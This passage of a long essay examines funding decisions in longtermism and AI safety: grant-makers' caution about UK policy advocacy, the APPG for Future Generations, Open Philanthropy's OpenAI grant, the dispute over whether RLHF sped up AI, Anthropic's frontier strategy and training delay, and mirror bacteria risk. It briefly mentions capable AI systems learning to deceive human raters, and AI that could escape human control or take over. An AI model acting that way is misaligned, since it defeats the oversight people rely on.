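Hilton worried that such advisers might collectively veto almost everything. Habryka answered that the managers rarely consulted more than one or two, but conceded that a negative opinion from an expert on policy or biosecurity probably meant no grant. Under the assumptions of the earlier veto calculation, two advisers would wrongly block a good project 29% of the time, far less often than ten would.

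Bergal also doubted the benefits. Many of the rejected applicants wanted to work on AI policy, and she thought people in the field had few good, concrete requests to make of governments. None of the rejected projects she remembered had a very large upside, so even a modest risk counted against them.

Hilton disagreed, citing a database of more than 250 policy proposals for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The number of proposals doesn't show that they are good, but Hilton also gave examples, such as more caution in military uses of AI. The two were partly discussing different projects, since none of the rejected applications Hilton knew of focused on AI. Hilton accepted that British AI policy had very little chance of preventing a catastrophe. Hilton roughly guessed that AI was three times as likely as biological and unknown dangers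 to cause one, but that those dangers were six times easier to address through British policy. If so, policy work on those dangers would be about twice as valuable as work on AI.

Habryka was probably the most sceptical of the managers. He doubted the value of policy analysts working inside government, and of the general strategy of placing clever allies there. He had seen this strategy fail several times, and many people with experience of it had told him they found it hard to think clearly inside government institutions. He also considered this kind of power-seeking somewhat uncooperative, and bad for the quality of thinking among longtermists. Hilton replied that none of the five applications resembled such a plan, and Habryka apologised for giving that impression. The Long-Term Future Fund had once been more open to the idea. Its *August 2019* list of grants includes $60,000 for Hilton,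 on behalf of a team called HIPE, to place a staff member within the government to support civil servants.

Habryka was open to some kinds of policy. When another commenter mentioned laws that cut lead pollution, which damages health and intelligence, he agreed that they could be a great intervention. He would probably be excited to fund a concrete policy on that scale, though he would first ask whether it might speed up dangerous technologies more than it helped people handle them.

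### Moss on the four risks

Ian David Moss, who works on improving how institutions make decisions, thought funders overrated the danger of accidental harm. He responded to each of Bergal's four risks.

Moss argued that the political process itself protects against harmful policies. Lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all try to influence the same decision, so a proposal rarely succeeds without support from people who want different things. This weakens good ideas but also stops many bad ones. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to produce a harmful policy. Unusually effective projects are the most likely to do so, and they are also the projects a funder most wants to find.

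Moss thought election campaigns were much more likely than ordinary advocacy to make an issue partisan. Bergal also thought most grants were very unlikely to do so. Even Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress, with support from two of the largest Democratic donors, had not politicised longtermism. But Flynn lost in the primary, so his campaign didn't show how Republicans would react in a general election.

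As for bad impressions, Moss reasoned that an off-putting or incompetent leader would make little progress and so waste only the funder's money. Bergal was less convinced, because people who want to meet policymakers often succeed, and the policymakers form an opinion of them even if the proposal fails. Moss added that longtermism now had credible allies, including several billionaires, who would influence its reputation more than any small project could. Such allies can also harm that reputation. One of those billionaires founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

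Moss responded to the concern about "taking up the space" by saying that governments have many points of access, and no single organisation can occupy them all. Bergal replied that the problem lay with other longtermists, who might think somebody was already doing the work or feel awkward about competing. She had seen this happen to other projects in effective altruism. Bergal's version of the concern is more plausible because it requires only that a few people who know each other avoid competing out of politeness.

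Moss and Bergal therefore disagreed mainly about impressions and crowding out, the hardest of the four to observe. Moss's broader complaint was that the funders Moss knew formed an overall impression of a project instead of describing specific ways it could go wrong, estimating the probabilities and comparing them with the benefits. Moss added that they almost never assessed the risk of doing nothing. Bergal said the managers didn't have time to analyze every application in detail and preferred to spend their time on those with unusually high potential. Moss accepted this but didn't think extreme caution was the right substitute for detailed analysis.

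### What a refusal can cost

Hilton named several drawbacks to rejecting applications. A grant can make a project safer, for example by paying for a communications specialist. An applicant who doesn't get the money may go ahead anyway, with less help and more chance of a blunder. Some projects are also meant to reduce risk, such as those that help academics deal with policymakers.

A group without funding can also miss a policy window. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers were unusually willing to discuss preparing for disasters, but a group that had to spend that year looking for money could not take advantage of this. Moss pointed out that if longtermists don't seek a policymaker's attention, somebody with worse ideas may get it.

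Hilton also feared that if funders held action to a much higher standard than research, ambitious people in the movement would turn to writing papers, and those who wanted to change policy would feel unwelcome. By 2021 many talented people who could have started policy projects were not doing so, partly because they believed there was no money.

These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the law that a rejected applicant would have improved, whereas people can trace the harm from a bad grant to the fund.

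The two sides also preferred different safeguards. As Hilton understood it, funders wanted a very senior person whom they already knew, perhaps with 20 years' experience. Bergal said 20 years was too high a bar but seniority did count. Hilton preferred to choose projects carefully and plan how to manage their risks, because senior people often bring political baggage while junior ones attract little attention.

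The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, shows what seniority can achieve. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, feared that CSET might draw attention to AI and cause premature regulation, but funded its creation because it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Nuño Sempere later read CSET's testimony to Congress for *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) and found most of it careful and nuanced. He also noticed that some of its positions, such as welcoming skilled people from China, followed party lines and might eventually make CSET look partisan.

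### The parliamentary group

Hilton's 2019 grant supported the kind of work that the managers were wary of. An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, brings together members of both Houses of the UK Parliament who share an interest. It has official recognition but no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies often pay for its staff. Cambridge students set up the APPG for Future Generations in 2017. Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight, became its paid secretariat in March 2019. They organised events, researched policy and helped members prepare speeches, letters and bills.

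The 2020 impact report of the APPG for Future Generations put the cost of the first 15 months at £38,000. Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75, although Brexit took up most of Parliament's attention. The group had not yet changed any law or policy, but it had helped persuade the House of Lords to create a one-year committee on how the country assesses and manages risk. The staff believed nobody else was calling for such an inquiry.

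Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, covered the next 13 months, when the group's work cost £63,500, and counted two more successes. First, the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment after Hilton's policy paper. Second, the group helped the Scottish MP Philippa Whitford draft a resolution for a law to protect future generations. Scottish National Party members passed it at their conference, and most of its content went into the party's manifesto. The Scottish government then planned to appoint a commissioner for future generations.

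In the 2022 dispute, Hilton said the group produced a policy change about every nine months for £35,000. The two reports together list three successes in 28 months for £101,500, or one every nine months for about £34,000. But the staff accepted low pay. At the salaries they could have earned elsewhere, the first period would have cost about £80,000, which raises the average to at least £48,000 per success.

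The figure also includes promises counted as results. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), published under the name weeatquince, Hilton checked what had come of those promises and lowered several of the original scores.

| | Risk assessment, 2021 | Risk assessment, 2025 | Scotland, 2021 | Scotland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
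| Group's share of the work | 85% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| Chance it would not have happened without the group | 67% | 67% | 95% | 95% |

The 2025 score for risk assessment also covers the Lords committee. Hilton cut the group's share of the work because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. The last row measures something different. If ten organisations each take a necessary step towards a new law, each can claim that the law would not have passed without it. A funder that adds up these claims will count the same law ten times.

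The 67% also gives a reason to be cautious about easy wins, which might have happened anyway. Before writing the paper, Hilton would have put the chance of the review happening without it at less than 10%. The government agreed so readily that Brian and Hilton raised that estimate to about a third, since officials may already have been planning the review.

By December 2025 the government was looking five years ahead instead of two for some risks, and appeared to rely less on misleading "reasonable worst-case" scenarios. The public risk register still left out very unlikely disasters, and the rules on spending had not changed. Scotland had no commissioner, and Hilton thought it was somewhat unlikely to get one. If the two British successes count as one change and Scotland as none, the group spent £101,500 for a 67% chance of having made the difference, or about £150,000 per change. That is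 more than four times the original figure but would still be cheap for a lasting improvement in how a country prepares for disasters.

### Reviewers and critics

Outside reviewers were mostly favourable. In an explicitly tentative review, Sempere called the group very inexpensive and thought the relationships it was building would give later policy work a head start of more than two years. Sempere considered "poisoning the well" unlikely and worried more that the group might displace a better one, or that its leaders might be unsuited to running a much larger organisation. Like Bergal, Sempere saw few ambitious proposals for the group to promote.

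Giving What We Can's *Secretariat to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* also reports that Founders Pledge, which advises donors, evaluated the group positively, finding early influence on policy and a clear plan for growth. Giving What We Can used to recommend the group because of this evaluation. It stopped when it began to rely only on evaluators it had investigated itself, so the change wasn't a judgment on the group. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists the group among organisations it has vetted and funded, so Founders Pledge is less independent than an outside reviewer.

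The strongest criticism concerned the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which the group supported and its co-chair, Lord Bird, had introduced. The bill would require the government to set long-term goals and assess how its policies affect future generations. Two effective altruists who agreed with this aim argued that the bill could do significant harm. It told public bodies to meet present needs "without compromising" those of future generations, wording that opponents of almost any new railway or power station could use in court. They said that a similar law in Wales had led to the cancellation of a road whose expected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. They also worried that the bill could damage effective altruism's reputation, because many people thought the movement was behind it.

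Hilton agreed with some of this and would have removed the role for the courts. But Lord Bird's office controlled the text, and Hilton saw the bill as a campaigning tool with no realistic chance of becoming law. The office had filled it with ideas to attract more supporters. One critic replied that a failed bill can still be the starting point for a later one. Events in Scotland support this. Whitford had set out to introduce a version of the bill there, and its main duty ended up in a governing party's manifesto.

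The group tried to limit the harm. It kept a fair balance of parties, obtained forewords for its risk paper from a Conservative and a Labour MP, and helped redraft the bill to appeal to Conservatives. A Conservative MP then introduced a version in the House of Commons. Brian and Hilton accepted that they might lose control of such a broad idea by promoting it. In Scotland, the title of the planned law changed to "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development", probably because other charities preferred that language.

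There is no clear sign that the group made the issue partisan or kept out a better organisation. Hilton found that others, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had continued the work on risk. The group's difficulty was funding, which none of Bergal's four risks covers. Hilton could not raise enough money to expand, and in February 2021 cut back to one day a week. More support came later, and by June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, to which the Long-Term Future Fund belongs, according to the reference entry *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

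Baylon took over in 2022 and shifted the group's focus towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, which may not have been what some donors thought they were funding. In early 2024 Baylon had to step away because of a family emergency. The group had no steady income to pay a stand-in, and it lost its official registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Its long inquiry into long-term policymaking, which took evidence from former ministers and heads of the civil service, remained unpublished. Hilton's main strategic regret was not pursuing more specific policies on specific risks.

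### Two proposals that came too early

An earlier attempt gives some support to Bergal's doubt about concrete proposals. Around 2014, a team from the Centre for Effective Altruism drew up hundreds of policy options and held more than a dozen meetings with British policymakers. Niel Bowerman, one of the team, reported that the policymakers set most of the ideas aside, usually because they would cost money or lose political support. The team judged two of the more promising ideas premature.

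One was an international panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel could summarise a scientific consensus, but experts on biotechnology disagreed about whether some dangerous research should happen at all. They also had less reason to take part than climate scientists, who had gained funding from warnings about the climate, because warnings about biotechnology could lead to restrictions on their own work. Steve Stedman, a former United Nations official, consulted more than fifty experts about the idea. He found no senior scientist willing to champion it and returned the rest of his funding.

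The other was a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. Parliamentary committees mainly summarise what witnesses tell them, and researchers had done little work on possible responses. The inquiry would probably have produced weak recommendations and used up the time of the few politicians who cared.

Policymakers accepted that there was a problem more readily than Bowerman expected. They then asked what to do about it, and the team had least to say on that question. Meetings were also easier to get than expected, which supports Bergal's point that a project can make an impression on policymakers before it has anything useful to propose.

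The team lost little by holding back. It still circulated a report on technological risks in several government departments and contributed a chapter to the Government Chief Scientist's annual report. Six years later the House of Lords set up a committee on risk, with a broader subject. By then there was more research, and a pandemic had made the topic urgent. The parliamentary group also had staff who could ask for the committee. Waiting was probably right in 2014, but it succeeded partly because somebody had later funded people to act.

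### Advocacy money in 2025 and 2026

Similar complaints arose about AI in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund. In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that funders had spent too much on research and too little on advocacy, which left many good ideas "orphaned", with nobody to work out the details or promote them to politicians. Bergal had treated a shortage of concrete proposals as a reason to limit advocacy, but Green-Lowe thought that limiting advocacy had partly caused the shortage.

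Green-Lowe had an obvious stake, and a funder might reasonably have thought other projects better. But Green-Lowe said that, after several conversations, donors had given no detailed explanation beyond their overall judgment, much as Hilton's applicants had reported. Green-Lowe blamed a lack of formal criteria and of political experience among funders, many of whom came from academic research. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview Philanthropy, another funder, advertised for an AI policy expert in June, but Green-Lowe considered these steps too small and too late.

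By 2026 AI safety research organisations were receiving hundreds of millions of dollars, and grant-makers were struggling to spend all the money available. Advocacy still received far less. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety organisation free to lobby without a fixed limit spent $310,000. Fear of doing harm is only part of the reason advocacy gets less money than research. US tax law restricts how much lobbying an ordinary charity can do, and donors usually can't deduct gifts to non-profits that may lobby freely. A foundation that gives only to ordinary charities will therefore tend to favour research, even if its staff have no objection to advocacy.

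## Safety funding and the founding of AI companies

People who feared advanced AI helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics argue that their money, research and contacts brought dangerous systems closer. This history gives a reason to doubt that funding research is safer than funding advocacy, which the funders in these disputes generally took it to be.

### How the three companies began

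The oldest link between safety funding and AI companies is through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it began to focus on the dangers of AGI instead, after its staff realised that such a system might cause human extinction. Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, the first AI company with the stated mission of building AGI. Google now owns DeepMind.

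An introduction is a small contribution, and Hassabis and Legg might have found another investor. But DeepMind started in 2010, before AI attracted much public attention, so probably few investors were willing to back it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and its leaders were worried about the risks of advanced AI. Even so, most of its early work went into making AI more capable.

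According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models. They set up this second frontier company as a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance profit against a public mission, and gave an independent trust the power to elect most of the board.

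In the last two cases, it is hard to say what would have happened without concern about safety. The same researchers might have joined an existing company and advanced AI there, but then fewer companies would have been competing.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded CSET, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a larger grant for general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other member.

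The foundation gave its reasons in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It thought a few companies at the forefront of AI would shape how researchers treated safety, how seriously outsiders took the subject and what governments heard about it. OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. If AGI or something like it arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. The foundation also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship that would be useful in many situations to a bet on one line of research.

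Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements but expected that new ones might arise. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Friends who talk every day are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The foundation did consult other AI companies and safety organisations before deciding.

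It did not list the possibility that its money or endorsement would speed up AI, which is now the main criticism of the grant. Karnofsky has since said that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

The size of the grant drew criticism immediately. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), calculated that it exceeded all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI was mainly getting the public support of a respected safety funder, rather than money. Later that year the foundation recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), an eighth of OpenAI's grant.

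### What the money and the seat changed

The charge that the grant sped up AI depends on how easily OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere. One defender of the grant, after rereading the correspondence with Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. OpenAI already existed, and its original backers had promised up to $1 billion. The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have sought new investors and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019, when it actually did. If so, the grant may even have delayed OpenAI's commercialization.

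A critic replied that AI research depends on luck and that more money buys more attempts, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 100 draws, its chance of at least one breakthrough was 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The grant would pay for another 30 draws, raising the chance to about 73%, a large effect for one grant. If OpenAI could have spent the full $1 billion without the grant, it was almost certain to succeed anyway, and the grant made almost no difference. OpenAI had been promised up to $1 billion but might not have received it all, so the truth may lie between these cases.

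It is even harder to find out what the seat achieved. When Elon Musk left the board about two years after OpenAI's founding, OpenAI listed Karnofsky among the four remaining members. The defender says that Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand account, people at the foundation believed the seat had led to real improvements but could not describe them because of confidentiality agreements. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which outsiders still can't determine.

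The board seat clearly did not keep OpenAI a pure non-profit or prevent it from starting a commercial race. A board member with one vote in four can raise objections but can't impose a policy. The grant may still have been a reasonable bet in 2017, since the foundation said it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large benefit. But the foundation never publicly weighed that benefit against the chance of speeding up AI.

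### Did human feedback make chatbots profitable?

The same charge applies to research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted AI systems to do what people intend. He first considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human ratings would be more convincing. OpenAI later used the method to train its chatbot ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in late 2022.

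Christiano defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so few were interested in what would go wrong with it. He expected the simple version of this training to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good and a capable system might learn to deceive them. But he thought researchers could make little progress on these harder problems until somebody had built the simple version. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

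Oliver Habryka, the sceptical fund manager, disputed this in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier to much less public excitement. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

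Christiano credited other causes, namely that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, and that the public had not noticed how far AI had already come. He thought OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same result by training the model to imitate good dialogues. Habryka considered imitation much less flexible, particularly for stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things.

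There was some evidence on each side. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two versions of one model, the earlier trained mostly on good examples and the later with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, although OpenAI may have changed other things between the versions. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he thought was too aggressive to sell. Sydney had apparently been trained without RLHF, but this was an outsider's guess.

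The two men were closer to agreement when they estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive. Habryka put total yearly investment in AI, broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than one week. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall. Habryka thought that this money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it went directly towards AGI, which would raise the estimate of one to two weeks to three to ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, a risk that an average estimate would obscure.

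These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano made a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, or a few days in total. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Part of the defence is that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter objected that if so, Christiano can't claim credit for the method's benefits either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. This is right, but any assessment must then use the same counterfactual for benefits and harms. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they gained a year of experience with its flaws and gave companies a year's head start on better products. It is also hard to tell how long the method would have taken without them. Habryka noted that the only other company with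 a comparable system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, so its work was hardly an independent discovery.

The harm from losing a week also changes over time. Christiano argued that a week mattered little in 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce the danger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. If he is right, speeding up AI by two weeks now takes away a much larger share of the time left.

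### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders accepted that building powerful AI was dangerous and decided to do it anyway. They argued that somebody has to study powerful systems to learn what the dangers are, and that a careful company can raise standards elsewhere, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot but held it back for more safety tests, partly to avoid starting a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that OpenAI started the race about three months later by launching ChatGPT, and that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic's restraint had delayed the race very little because a competitor was so close behind. Amodei suspected that he had made the right choice but didn't think it was clear-cut.

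There is better evidence that competitors copy Anthropic's promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not train or release models above certain levels of risk without matching safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. In September 2026 Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. The promises have been harder to keep. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were led to expect, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone if its safeguards were inadequate.

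Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic pushes others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while also pushing them to be careful. A company could set a good example without leading the race. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who argues that if the company most worried about AI is building it, everybody else can feel entitled to build it too.

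Whether the strategy helps depends on how large these effects are. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym, imagined that AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it quickly and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of leading, taking part raises the overall chance from 60% to 70%. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying lowers both chances by more than 10 percentage points, the world would be better off if Anthropic did not take part. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much hurrying lowers the chances.

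METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

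The estimate may exaggerate the general improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Still, progress was faster than some well-informed people expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

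Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced a public statement against the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that suit it. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

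More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed the statement, but they wanted different things. Some favour faster AI development, and others had helped to found rival or neighbouring companies, so their signatures can't all count as support for the view that Anthropic moves too fast. The statement is strongest on the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct, and it leaves open whether AI would be safer if the company had never existed.

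The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* makes a charge that matters more for field-building, that researchers hesitate to criticise Anthropic for fear of losing grants or jobs because its leaders built much of the AI safety field and now supply nearly all its money. This dependence could grow, since the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. "Nearly all" is probably an exaggeration, given the other foundations in the field, but a safety field does need some funders with no stake in the companies it examines.

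### The six-week delay as a patch

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied by then. Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports his explanation that six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

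This fits the definition of a patch, since Anthropic keeps its place at the frontier and tries to make its next step safer. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, based on a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The six-week delay stops one stage of work on one model while Anthropic's other research continues.

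Amodei also announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He proposed a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, so small delays add up. In his estimates, Lifland assumes that companies follow the rule throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

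| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks even the longer period would not be enough, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China.

Counting only the days of delay leaves out part of the benefit. Better security could stop a rival or a hostile government from stealing the model. Rojas (2026) also reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. Losing their work on new capabilities may set Anthropic back more than the calendar delay does. A later launch could also reduce sales or let a less careful company take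 the lead. But if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, Anthropic has probably given up little of its technical lead, and the delay can't plausibly be called a great sacrifice.

Outsiders also can't verify that Anthropic delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, and it is unlikely to have invented the delay outright because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Its share price rose on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. An independent evaluator with access to the training schedule and the safety tests would make Anthropic's account much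 more credible.

### Patches for field-builders

A funder can attach conditions to its grants. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, it asked for a board seat, planned a full review after three years and avoided providing too large a share of OpenAI's income. But the seat gave it inside knowledge that it could not share with other funders, and its small share of the budget gave it less influence. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. Conditions therefore work best with grantees that have few other sources of money, such as a new research group. A funder could ask such a group to assess, before it publishes a result, whether that result would help companies build stronger models. This takes up researchers' time, and good applicants may go to a funder that asks for less.

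Field-builders can also select people for judgement as well as ability. A training programme might ask applicants when they would refuse to work on a project, or follow their decisions for a year before recommending them to an AI company. The programme would then train fewer people, and the selectors may favour those who already agree with them. Campos and Schiff mention the criticism that AI safety is already a "near-monoculture". Selection is also a weak safeguard against the harm in this case, because a programme can screen out reckless people more easily than careful people who make mistakes. Dario Amodei and Christiano had both thought hard about the risks and were among the advisers Open Philanthropy trusted most on AI. Amodei went on to found a frontier company, and Christiano helped to develop RLHF.

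A third option is to keep some work unpublished, or to share it only with people who need it. Anthropic did this when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, argued that the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, so readers can't tell how much of the secrecy serves safety.

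Keeping safety research secret also keeps a method from people who might find its faults. Christiano thinks studying the dangers of RLHF is far more likely to prevent them than hoping nobody thinks of using it, which he considers unrealistic. Withholding a paper makes most sense when the result would help companies a great deal and other safety researchers very little. RLHF was useful to both, so holding back the first paper for a year might have delayed better chatbots, but it would also have delayed outside research on how the method fails.

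## The warning against mirror bacteria

Biologists faced a similar choice about whether to publish on mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet created. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create them. The warning followed almost three years of private discussion. Some of the 38 had once hoped to create the bacteria themselves.

### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. Proteins contain left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

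Handedness matters because immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the article that made the warning public, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that many immune receptors would fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Later defences, such as antibodies, would also be weak because they depend partly on that early detection. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants have defences that seem to share this weakness.

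Outside the body, viruses and small predators keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them, but some nutrients have no handedness. The authors could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

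These are predictions from known biology, and nobody can fully confirm them without making the organism.

### A popular idea and a funded inquiry

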